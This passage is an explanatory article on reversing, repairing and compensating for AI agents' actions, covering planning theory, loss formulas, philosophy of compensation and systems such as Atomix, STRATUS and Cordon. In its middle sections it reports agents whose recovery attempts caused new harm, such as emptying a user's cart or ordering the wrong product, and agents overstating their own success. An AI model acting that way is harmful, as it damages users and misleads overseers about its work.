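Even when fairness holds, the agent may need any number of attempts. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that orders the item in its cart. Returning a shipped item costs 10, and every other step costs 1. To restore the earlier state, the agent has to cancel or return the order, search for the item again and put it back in the cart, which costs 3 if the order has not shipped and 12 if it has. But the item may become unavailable just as the agent tries to add it, forcing another search. The order is still strongly reversible,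 but because this can happen repeatedly, the cost of reversing it has no upper limit.

The cost of undoing the order exactly is unbounded only because the item must go back in the cart. A customer who no longer wants the item would be satisfied once the agent had returned it, at a cost of 10. Placing the order is therefore compensable at a bounded cost.

Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from a set of benchmarks. They showed that 900 were at least weakly reversible and 158 were irreversible, but could not classify the other 813. Of the 900, 383 could always be undone in a limited number of steps. For another 506, the policies they found always undid the action but could take any number of attempts. All but two of those 506 came from a single benchmark, so the proportion is weak evidence about actions in general. The search considered only the variables in each action's preconditions,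 and a wider search might find policies that limit the number of attempts.

### As hard as planning

Researchers often say that checking reversibility is "as hard as planning", because any planning problem can be restated as a question about undoing an action. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a blank state, a "start" action that leads from the blank state to the problem's initial state, and an "end" action that leads from any goal state back to the blank state. The agent can reverse "start" only by reaching the goal and then taking "end". A program that could always tell whether "start" was reversible could therefore tell whether any planning problem had a solution.

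Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with problem size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. EXPSPACE contains the problems it can solve with exponential memory, and NEXPTIME contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem there.

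| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can the agent reverse an action that has one outcome? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is an action weakly reversible? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is an action strongly reversible? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible by one policy for all starting states? | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Is a general type of action reversible, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
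| Does one reverse plan work for a general type of action in all states? | PSPACE-complete |

The proven lower and upper bounds on the fourth question's difficulty still don't match. Med and colleagues explain that the question is awkward because a policy's next action depends only on the current state. If the ways back to two different starting states pass through the same state, the policy gives the same action there for both, even if they need different ones.

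The last two rows come from *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026), which studies general types of action, such as "load a parcel into a truck", without naming the parcel or the truck. No program can determine in every case whether such an action can be undone if the set of objects is not fixed and the question may include an arbitrary logical condition on the starting states. But when one reverse plan has to work everywhere, the question is no harder for a general type than for a single action. A developer could then check "load" once and rely on the result for every parcel and truck.

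These results describe the worst case. No known method is fast on every problem, so a checker has to be allowed to answer "don't know", and an agent should not treat that answer as a yes. Some checks can still be fast. Daum and colleagues say their planner succeeded so often because typical actions affect only a few facts. An agent that knows its current state can also check only whether it could get back to that state from each possible outcome. This is just as hard in the worst case, but the agent doesn't have to consider the other states in which it might have taken the action.

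### The verdict depends on the model

Whether a flight can be undone depends on what the model includes. The ZenoTravel flight is undoable because fuel in that benchmark is free. If the modeller adds a fuel bill, the same three steps bring back the plane but not the money, and the flight becomes compensable at best. If the model includes the plane's total flying hours, no sequence of flights can reduce that total. If it includes an air traffic controller's memory of the landing, no action in the model can remove that either.

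The counter makes the flight unrectifiable because it replaces "five hours" with "six hours", removing a fact that the agent can't restore. The memory only adds a fact, so the flight remains rectifiable. That seems right for an air traffic controller, but the email to the client was excused on the same grounds.

Asking whether an action can be undone is useless if the model includes too much or too little detail. No action can be undone in a model with a clock, because no action turns back time, while every action can be undone in a model without any facts, because it has only one state.

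Leaving facts out of a model can make a planner think an action can be undone when it can't, but will never make it miss a real undo. Chrpa and colleagues show that if there is no way back in a simplified model that keeps only some of the variables, there is none in the full model either. A way back in the simplified model may fail in the full one, because it may depend on, or disturb, something the simplified model omits. For example, a planner that ignores money may mistake a compensable action for an undoable one. Leaving out actions can cause the opposite error. If the model has no "restore from backup" command, the planner may conclude that a deletion is irreversible when it isn't.

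The state can also include the agent's list of tasks. In hierarchical planning, an agent breaks large tasks into smaller ones and keeps a list of those left to do. *Reversibility and Reachability in HTN Planning* (Med, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between restoring the world, restoring the list and restoring both. If the agent can only carry out tasks on the list, without breaking any of them down further, each completed task makes the list shorter. The agent can then never restore the list, even if a later task puts the world back as it was.

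A model of a cloud service might record only whether each disk exists. A planner using it would conclude that an agent can undo deleting a disk by creating another with the same name, although the new disk would be empty. If the model also recorded each disk's contents, the planner would find a way to undo the deletion only if there was a backup to copy from.

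## How should the cost of a repair be counted?

A planner may find that there is a way to repair an action without finding out what the repair would cost or how likely it is to work. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent act needs to know both. The loss from a mistaken but compensable action depends on four quantities:

- c, the cost of attempting the repair, whether or not it works;
- r, the loss that remains as residue if it works;
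- q, the chance that it works within the recovery window;
- D, the loss if it fails.

The expected loss is then

L = c + q·r + (1 − q)·D.

Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel room for $200. Cancelling takes $5 worth of someone's time. The hotel has a 90% chance of accepting the cancellation and keeping a $40 fee, and a 10% chance of refusing, which leaves the company paying the full $200. L is 5 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 200 = $61, about 50% more than the fee.

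If an agent can undo an action freely and with certainty, c and r are 0, q is 1, and L is 0. If an action is irreversible, q is 0, so spending c is pointless and the loss is D. Between these extremes, a repair is worth attempting only if L is less than D, which requires c to be less than q·(D − r). For the hotel room, c is $5 and q·(D − r) is $144.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula allows a repair only two outcomes, but many repairs partly work. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features, such as undo commands and saved checkpoints, in 38 AI agent products. The task recovered fully in 19 cases, partially in 54 and not at all in 45, while 10 were unclear. These figures suggest that partial recovery is common enough to need its own term in the formula, though they aren't a failure rate, because people mostly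 file reports when something breaks.

A repair can also do new damage. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that wrote code to operate simulated apps. They examined 143 cases in which a block of code failed after some of its changes had taken effect and the agent then tried again. In 30 of them, the agent's further actions caused harm that remained at the end of the run. In most of the 30, the agent repeated something it had already done. In others, it emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled or ordered the wrong product. The rate was 24.6% when weighted to represent all the failures in their collection. Nearly all the cases came from one shopping app, and most of the models were old or small, so the rate may not apply to current agents. Trofimov and Novikov also note that some of the wrong orders may have been ordinary mistakes, unrelated to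 the failure.

If a repair has a chance h of causing an extra loss E, the formula needs another term, h·E. For example, a 10% chance that the agent also cancels a colleague's room, at a cost of $150, would raise L for the hotel booking from $61 to $76.

The single number q combines the chance that someone notices the mistake in time with the chance that the repair then works. If there is only an 80% chance that anyone spots the wrong booking before the cancellation deadline, q falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and L rises from $61 to about $90. (The true figure is $1 lower, because nobody spends $5 cancelling a booking they haven't noticed.)

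There may also be several possible repairs, each with its own L. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes recovery as choosing both which safe state to aim for and how to reach it. The company might cancel the room, move the booking to another week or give the room to a colleague. The time and money spent finding out which is best belong in c. According to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), such a diagnosis is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does.

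Finally, L is an average, so repairs with the same L can carry very different risks. A repair that always costs $10 has the same L as one that costs nothing 99 times in 100 and $1,000 the other time. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses this by limiting both the expected loss and the chance of a loss above some threshold. If the threshold were $100 and the permitted chance 0.5%, only the first repair would pass.

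### Acting now or waiting

An agent that is unsure whether an action is a mistake can often wait and find out. Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, while studying decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that leaves a forest standing can still cut it down next year, but it can't undo the cutting.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefit of an irreversible project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with average values will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind risk.

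*Quasi-option value* is the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible commitment. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its user wants it to place a certain order. The order gains 10 if the agent is right and loses 40 if it is wrong. The agent can wait for the user to confirm, but the delay costs 1. If the user says no, the agent doesn't place the order.

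| If the order is | Acting now is worth | Waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Freely undoable | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 8 |
| Repairable at an expected loss of L | 9 − 0.1L | 8 |

When the order is irreversible, ordering now has a positive expected value, but waiting is better. An agent that compared ordering now only with never ordering would miss this and order now. When the order can be undone for free, waiting wastes 1. When a mistake can be repaired, ordering now beats waiting only if L is below 10.

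The limit of 10 is the cost of waiting divided by the chance of a mistake, 1 ÷ 0.1. If the agent were 99% sure, the limit would be 100. That is more than the 40 it stands to lose, so it should act at once even if no repair is possible.

The limit also determines how reliable a repair has to be. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and works with probability q, leaving a residue worth 3 if it works and the full loss of 40 if it fails. Then L = 41 − 37q, which is below the limit of 10 only if the repair works at least about 84% of the time.

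Economists have also treated reversibility as a matter of degree. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* describes a model in which a single number, much like L here, measures how far an owner can reverse an investment.

Waiting isn't always the cautious choice. The cost of waiting has to include whatever the delay rules out, such as a room that sells out in the meantime. Waiting also has to bring information, because *Information and the concept of option value* shows that option value in Arrow, Fisher and Henry's sense can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. The effect that Henry described can disappear in more complicated problems. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another.

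### When compensation makes a person whole

Every loss so far has been an amount that someone can add up and repay, but this is harder to do when a mistake affects a person's life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than they would have been without the harmful act. By this definition, a person may be fully compensated even though their life now looks quite different, and r would then be zero despite a large residue.

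In *Theories of compensation* (1989), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that there are two ways of leaving someone no worse off. *Means-replacing* compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. *Ends-displacing* compensation gives them something else to enjoy, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement, and may leave them as well off as before but "differently off".

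Suppose an agent mistakenly cancels a guest's flight to a wedding. A seat on another flight that morning would give the guest another means of getting there. If the guest misses the wedding, a $600 payment can only serve other ends.

Many economists would see no important difference. If the guest would have been equally happy with the wedding or the $600, the payment leaves them no grounds for complaint, and the airline or the agent's owner should choose whichever remedy is cheaper. Goodin replied that this ignores consent. He imagined someone selling his house without asking him, then pointing out that the price was so good that he would have agreed. Though he might well have agreed, the sale took the decision away from him. An artist who sells a unique painting also exchanges something irreplaceable for money, but does so by choice. Forcing people to swap one goal for another also disrupts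 plans they may have built their lives around.

Goodin found some support in existing policy. Of 18 kinds of financial help for ill or injured people in the United Kingdom, only four or five paid anything for suffering or lost abilities, while the rest mostly replaced income or covered extra expenses. He took this as a sign that societies prefer to replace means. The pattern could also arise because pain is hard to price.

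He concluded that preventing the loss of irreplaceable things is better than compensating for it. People should still receive whatever compensation is possible after a loss, but the prospect of paying it doesn't justify causing the loss. He gave the example of a government that pays £100,000 to a soldier's widow, which is quite different from using that sum as the value of a soldier's life when deciding whether to buy flak jackets. The same objection applies to setting D equal to the payment owed if a repair fails.

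*The Irreplaceability of Place* argues that both kinds of compensation fail people from small island states who lose their homeland. It adds that offering them different ends may even increase the harm, whereas Goodin thought this was surely better than nothing.

Even perfect compensation only returns people to where they started. In *Compensation and redistribution*, Goodin calls compensatory justice "profoundly conservative" because it normally restores the earlier distribution of goods, whether or not that distribution was fair.

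### Harming first and paying later

If victims can be fully compensated, an agent might seem free to harm anyone its owner is willing to pay. Nozick asked why a society should ever forbid a harmful act rather than permit it as long as the victim is fully compensated.

One of Nozick's answers concerns price. Suppose an agent takes a meeting room that someone else has reserved. The agent's user would have paid up to $100 for the room, and the other person would have given it up for $30. Paying $30 afterwards is full compensation, but it gives the user the whole $70 gain from the exchange. If the two had bargained first, they would probably have shared that gain. Nozick called the price they would have reached *market compensation* and thought the best way to discover it was to let them negotiate.

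Another answer is that people fear some harms even when they expect to be compensated. If someone tells you that they may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if they do, you are likely to spend the month worrying. Everyone else who hears of such a system will worry too, and most of them will never receive anything because nobody will break their arms. By contrast, few people would worry that someone might borrow their car and fully pay for it. Nozick also pointed out that some injuries are beyond compensation, that the person who causes a harm may be unable to pay, and that some people will escape without paying.

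He thought that some acts should be permissible without prior consent when nobody can identify or reach the person affected, or when doing so would cost more than the act is worth. The person would have to be compensated afterwards, and the act must not cause general fear. He admitted that he hadn't found a precise rule for which acts should be allowed. An agent that can ask the affected person with a short message would rarely be in either situation.

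Nozick himself raised a weakness in the argument from fear. If people grew up with frequent, unpredictable harms, they might stop fearing them, and the reason for forbidding those harms would disappear. His discussion is also part of a larger argument that a minimal state could be legitimate. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, contends that this larger argument fails at every step. However, the points about price and fear don't depend on the larger argument.

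### Who bears the loss

L is the total loss, regardless of who bears it. In the ordering example, suppose a mistake has an L of 8 and the whole loss falls on a stranger. Acting is worth 9 − 0.8 = 8.2 in total, which is better than waiting. But the user gets the full 9, and the stranger bears an expected loss of 0.8 without having agreed to it. If the user has to pay for the mistake, the total is unchanged, but the user's share falls to 8.2 and the stranger loses nothing, provided the payment really makes up for the harm.

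So a low L shows at most that those who gain could afford to compensate those who lose, not that they will. Nozick listed three ways to allocate the cost of aircraft noise: leave it with the people living near the airport, spread it across society, or charge the airlines and their passengers. He thought the last was fairest, if it was feasible. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to charge the person or company that benefits from its work, since the agent has no money of its own.

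Small losses spread over many people are easy to overlook. Nozick observed that if someone imposes a 20-cent cost on every person in the United States, no individual has enough at stake to sue. If an agent sends a mistaken notice to 10,000 customers and wastes a minute of each person's time, they lose about 167 hours in total, but the agent's owner may receive no complaints. The passengers turned away in the earlier example are also easy to miss, because the cancellation left the airline's records in order.

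### Whose valuation counts

People may value the same residue very differently. A British commission planning a third airport for London asked residents what price would be just enough to compensate them for moving. Goodin reports that 8% said they wouldn't move at any price. He doubted that they would be worse off with £5 million than with a £5,000 house. He took them to mean that no amount of money could replace the friends and surroundings they would lose. If they are right, using the market price of a house for r leaves out the part of the loss that matters most to them.

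Even one person can value the same thing differently depending on what they are asked. Goodin cites a church that owned a Constable painting valued at £100,000 but had insured it for only a small fraction of that. The vicar explained that full insurance was pointless because the church never meant to sell the painting and could never replace it. Using the insured sum as D would greatly underestimate the loss. When something is irreplaceable, what its owner would pay to prevent its loss is a better guide than what they would insure it for.

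### Overestimating the chance of repair

An agent may estimate q itself, and agents tend to overrate their own abilities. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents how likely they were to have completed a task successfully. One Gemini model's estimates averaged 77%, while the true success rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work made their estimates more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models remained overconfident even after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. Both studies measured confidence about ordinary tasks, but there's no obvious reason for agents to judge repairs any better.

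Benchmarks that check whether repeated runs agree on the best way to recover from a failure can also mislead. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that this check can't distinguish a pair of actions that work 90% and 80% of the time from a pair that work 20% and 10% of the time. If every action fails, the runs agree perfectly because all the actions tie at zero. An estimate of q has to come from how often repairs succeed.

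That rate depends on the task and the model. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered without help from 55% of their errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. The desktop rate ranged from 46% to 66% across three models. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Many of the errors were probably easier to fix than a mistaken purchase, since they included slips such as typing into the wrong box.

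In the ordering example, L was 41 − 37q. An agent that believes its repairs work 95% of the time estimates L at about 6 and places the order without asking. If the repairs actually work 55% of the time, L is about 21, and acting is worth 6.9, compared with the 8 the agent would have gained by waiting for the user's answer.

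## How can software hold back, undo or compensate an AI agent's actions?

Software can restore an AI agent's own records to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the world the agent has acted on. The agent's *context* is the text its language model works from, including the user's instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. Zhai and colleagues point out that a program can always roll the context back by deleting everything after a certain point. How far it can roll back the outside world depends on what the agent did there.

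Many systems that run agents save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the agent's state. In *checkpoint replay*, the system restores the last checkpoint after a failure and the agent continues from there. This is harmless if the agent has only read information since the checkpoint. But if it paid a $500 invoice after the checkpoint and then crashed, the restored context has no record of the payment, so the agent pays again. A bank can reject a repeated request if both copies carry the same reference number, but a language model may not write the same request twice. *ACRFence* (2026) explains that if the new request has a different reference number, the bank may accept it as a separate payment. The paper also surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once.

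*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both an agent's context and the environment it works in. The system also keeps information from the abandoned attempt, so the agent can learn from its mistakes without repeating them. However, it can't retrieve a payment that has already reached a bank.

Rollback is rare in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27, about 6%, had any rollback mechanism. The paper describes its collection as a map of the field rather than a full count, so the figure is better evidence of what researchers have studied than of how many products lack an undo command.

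### Atomix

Since restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email, another approach is to delay the email until the rest of the task has succeeded. Holding back an effect until a stated condition is met is called *gating*. Gray proposed it in 1981 for actions such as dispensing cash. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, apply it to AI agents with a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Atomix treats effects differently according to their class:

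- *Reversible* effects, such as database entries and refundable bookings, happen at once. If the task fails, Atomix runs a compensating action.
- *Bufferable* effects, such as changes to local files, wait in a private holding area. Atomix applies them if the task succeeds and discards them if it fails.
- *Irreversible* effects, such as emails and money transfers, wait until the task has succeeded. In the meantime, the agent receives a message that its request is in a queue.

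An optional fourth class covers services that recognise repeated requests, as some payment services do. Atomix's "reversible" class includes both undoable and compensable actions, with a subclass for those that cost money to reverse.

Atomix handles each group of related actions as a transaction, in four stages:

1. **Record.** Each tool has an *adapter*, a short piece of code that lists what a call reads or changes, the class of its effect and how to compensate for it. Atomix records this information as the agent works.
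2. **Seal.** Once every call has finished or been cancelled, the program that runs the agent declares the list complete. If another effect turns up after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Check for earlier work.** Atomix waits until no earlier transaction can still change anything on the list.
4. **Commit or abort.** If the transaction commits, Atomix releases the effects it held back and treats the others as final. If it aborts, Atomix discards what it held back and compensates for the rest.

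The third stage matters when several agents work at once. Atomix numbers all reads and effects, giving later work higher numbers. Let e(T) be the highest number in transaction T. Each resource *r*, such as a customer's order, has a *frontier*, which can rise to a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches *r* has finished. T can commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ e(T) for every resource *r* that T has read or changed.

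Suppose transaction 7 is cancelling an order while transaction 9 is trying to change its delivery address. The order's frontier can't reach 9 until transaction 7 finishes, so the address change has to wait. If the cancellation commits, the information transaction 9 relied on is out of date. Atomix then aborts transaction 9 and lets the agent try again with the order's current state. Agents working on other orders don't have to wait.

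### A booking in Atomix

Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. The agent can cancel the reservations, so Atomix lets them go through immediately, and the agent receives real confirmation numbers. When the agent calls the email tool, Atomix stores the message and replies that it is queued.

If all the reservations succeed and no earlier transaction still affects them, Atomix commits and the email goes out. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and deletes the unsent email. An ordinary saga could also have cancelled the reservations, but if it had already sent the email, the traveller would have a confirmation for a trip that no longer existed.

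If a compensating cancellation succeeds but leaves a fee, Atomix marks the outcome as "unresolved" rather than "clean" and reports it to the operator.

Gating only works when the agent can continue without the action's result. If the agent emails the traveller to ask which hotel they prefer, the traveller can't answer while the email is held in the queue. The developer would have to send the question in one transaction and make the booking in another. Atomix leaves such divisions to the developer.

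Gating also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If a transaction is holding two emails, Atomix has to send one first, and the other may then fail. This problem led Zhang and colleagues to allow only one pivot in a transaction. Mohammadi and colleagues say that software outside the tools can't solve it, because the services would have to support a joint commit.

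### How well Atomix worked

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop. They used an agent running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and made its tool calls fail at random, either before the action took effect or after it did but before the agent received a reply. A task ended "cleanly" if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or unrepaired effects.

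| Method | No faults | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga-style compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At the 30% fault rate, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay finished 16. The other six methods, four of which the table leaves out, finished between 0% and 7% cleanly. A larger test with 114 runs and a 10% fault rate gave 67 clean results for Atomix and 61 for checkpoint replay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the tests don't show that Atomix is better than checkpoint replay at finishing tasks.

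Atomix's advantage over the other methods also depends on how the faults occur. When Mohammadi and colleagues made faults arrive in bursts of three, Atomix finished 20 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 18 for the agent with no protection. Real faults often come in bursts, for instance when a service goes down for a minute. The researchers describe their fault rates as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often real tools fail.

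The main argument for Atomix over checkpoint replay is how it handles irreversible actions. In a separate test, agents tried to send 500 messages that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or the information was out of date. Atomix blocked all of them. Checkpoint replay let through 200, saga-style compensation let through 400, and an agent with no protection sent all 500. Every method also delivered another 500 messages that should have gone out, so Atomix was not simply blocking everything. Two older methods also stopped every invalid message, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

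The result assumes that someone has classified every effect correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the irreversible action, 300 of the 500 messages escaped. The adapters also have to list everything a call reads or changes. When the lists were too narrow, 66 of 200 trials broke a rule about the data because Atomix couldn't detect the conflicts. A call that bypasses the adapters gets no protection.

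Even with correct labels, Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions. It stopped all 22 when a check was added just before a transaction commits. Without such a check, it would have released the email that revealed the company's lowest price, since no step in the task had failed.

### Who writes the compensation, and when

With Atomix, a developer writes the compensation for each tool before the agent starts work. Other systems leave more of this to a language model or avoid the need for it.

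*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses a language model to plan a task and then turns the plan into a saga. In one example, a traveller wants to visit Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000. The model proposes itineraries, and the traveller chooses one. The system then lists the bookings, pairs each with a cancellation and records which bookings depend on which. If the train to Cologne is full, the system cancels the affected bookings and replans that part of the trip.

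Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four language models from 2024 and 2025 on four planning problems. In one, friends were collecting each other from an airport before a wedding when an accident tripled travel times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver setting out for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM, which keeps a separate record of completed actions, handled the accident correctly. OpenAI's o1 also found a workable schedule, but they considered it too coarse. These case studies about arranging people and cars are evidence that the record helps with replanning, but they don't show that the model writes reliable cancellations.

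Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose each compensating action and its inputs, either of which the model may get wrong. RAC instead logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate for the completed calls, starting with those that depend on others. To cancel a flight, for example, it might take the confirmation number from the airline's earlier reply and pass it to the cancellation tool.

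RAC looks for the right compensating action first in the tool developer's description, then in the application developer's definitions. It uses a language model only if neither source provides one. After the rollback, it adds a summary to the agent's context so that the agent doesn't continue as if the flight were still booked. On complex problems, Perera and colleagues found RAC at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery led by a language model, in running time and in the amount of text the model had to process.

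If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This is reasonable for a tool that looks up flight times but wrong for one that sends emails, which has effects that RAC can't repair. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and forbids any action that cannot be undone. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. Before a repair agent changes part of the service, the system saves that part's state on a stack. If the repair makes things worse, a separate undo agent restores the saved states, starting with the latest. The undo agent follows a fixed procedure, so no one has to write a compensation for each repair. STRATUS also replaces some destructive actions with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume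 instead of deleting it.

To decide whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS calculates a severity score

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. A repair of up to 20 commands commits if the score at the end is no higher than at the start. It may rise in between. In one example, an upgrade takes the score from 15 to 22 and then down to 11, so it commits. Another ends at 30 because the new software is faulty, so the undo agent returns the service to its original state.

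Chen and colleagues proved that the severity seen between repairs never exceeds its starting level if undo is exact and only one agent makes changes at a time. They concede that exact undo is hard when a repair affects an application's own data or an outside service. On two benchmarks, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents. In a later comparison, *SREGym* (2026), STRATUS with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of successful repairs, which the benchmark's developers credited to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. The agent still has to come up with a good repair, though, and with a weaker model STRATUS had the lowest success rates in the comparison.

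### Checking the whole task before anything leaves

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays as many effects as possible to avoid compensation. It makes the agent's file changes in a *shadow* copy of the workspace, where the agent can read them while the real files stay the same. Messages and other external actions wait in an *outbox*. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the changes and messages together. If they pass, it updates the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards the shadow copy and cancels everything in the outbox.

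Cordon also tracks how each result came from earlier ones, so it can find problems that no single step reveals. Suppose an agent reads a log file that contains a password, summarises the log, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is a normal part of its job, so only a check that connects the message to the file can detect the mistake.

The test of Cordon used 45 tasks in which an agent's actions would break a policy. Without protection, all 45 violations took effect. Methods based on existing defences, such as checking each call separately, stopped 14 and detected another 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the tasks were designed around the kind of problem Cordon addresses, and the test used simplified versions of the existing defences rather than complete products. The result shows that checking a whole task can catch violations that separate checks miss, but not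 how often such violations occur in ordinary work.

In one task, a cleanup command would have deleted many files from a folder the agent was allowed to change. Cordon ran the command on the shadow copy, found that the deletions exceeded a limit, and discarded them. No one had to write an inverse for the command or restore a backup.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses the term "semantic atomicity" for the general rule that effects become visible only after the required checks succeed. If the checks don't succeed, the system rolls back or compensates for the effects it can. Software can run some of them, while others may need a person's approval.

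### When no one knows whether the action happened

Before software can compensate for an action, it has to establish that the action took place. This is difficult when a tool call times out, meaning that no reply arrives within the time allowed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) introduces a benchmark called Limbo, in which the agent receives the same timeout message in each of these situations:

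| What happens to the request | Safe response |
|---|---|
| The service never carries it out | Check, then send it again |
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | Check, then do nothing |
| The service carries it out 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Send it again with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| The service carries it out between 40 seconds and 2 hours after the agent sent it | Send it again with the same key |

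The *key* is a unique label that allows the service to recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it is often enough. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that this significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested. But checking doesn't help when the first request is still on its way. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay $500, gets no reply, and finds the balance unchanged. If it sends a second request without an idempotency key, both payments may go through a minute later. Stonebraker and colleagues' advice to check the balance and ask again is safe only if the first request can no longer take effect.

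*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that keys can expire, after which the service may treat a repeated request as new. A compensating action can also time out, leaving the agent unsure about both the original action and its repair. Cancelling too early can fail too, because a hotel may reply that there is nothing to cancel and then accept a booking request that was still on its way.

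Zhu and colleagues built a planner that considers every situation consistent with what the agent has observed, and rules out any action that could cause a new violation in one of them. They tested whether its advice helped language models recover from uncertain failures. With the advice, 30 of 58 attempts ended in a completion that the evidence showed to be safe, compared with 9 when the models had the evidence but no advice. The same safety check screened every action in both conditions, so the advice increased the number of tasks finished rather than the safety of the actions. In a separate test without language models, the planner and simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 tasks. The planner also had a list of every possible outcome of each request, which an agent using an unfamiliar service would not have.

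An agent can retry a request without good reason and still cause no duplicate, because the first request had failed. A benchmark that counts only duplicate actions would miss this error. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore scores whether the retry was justified separately from whether a duplicate occurred. It also notes that preventing duplicates still requires a service that can recognise repeated requests.

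When the service offers no key and no reliable way to check whether an action went through, the safest option may be to stop. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that marks such an action as "unknown" after a crash and doesn't send it again automatically. Cordon similarly resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through. These rules prevent duplicates, but they can leave a legitimate payment unmade until someone investigates.

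### Effects that others see before an abort

Gated and bufferable effects stay hidden until the transaction commits, but effects that happen immediately do not. When an agent using Atomix reserves a hotel room, the hotel may turn away another guest before Atomix aborts the trip and cancels the reservation. The frontiers can make other agents wait only if those agents also use Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff of working with unmodified outside services.

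The same problem affects STRATUS, even when its undo restores the service exactly. In Chen, Pan and colleagues' example of the faulty upgrade, the agent shuts down every running copy of a service, installs the new software and starts three copies. The undo agent then restores the old version. The formal record leaves out the states in between, so it shows only a severity of 15 both before and after the attempt. Customers who tried to use the service while no copies were running would still have found it down.

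Holding back the hotel reservation would keep it from affecting other guests, but the agent would have no confirmation number, and the room might sell out while the agent arranged the rest of the trip. Some services offer a compromise called *try-confirm-cancel*, in which the customer places a temporary hold and later confirms or cancels it. This can save the agent a cancellation fee, but other guests still can't book the room while the hold lasts.

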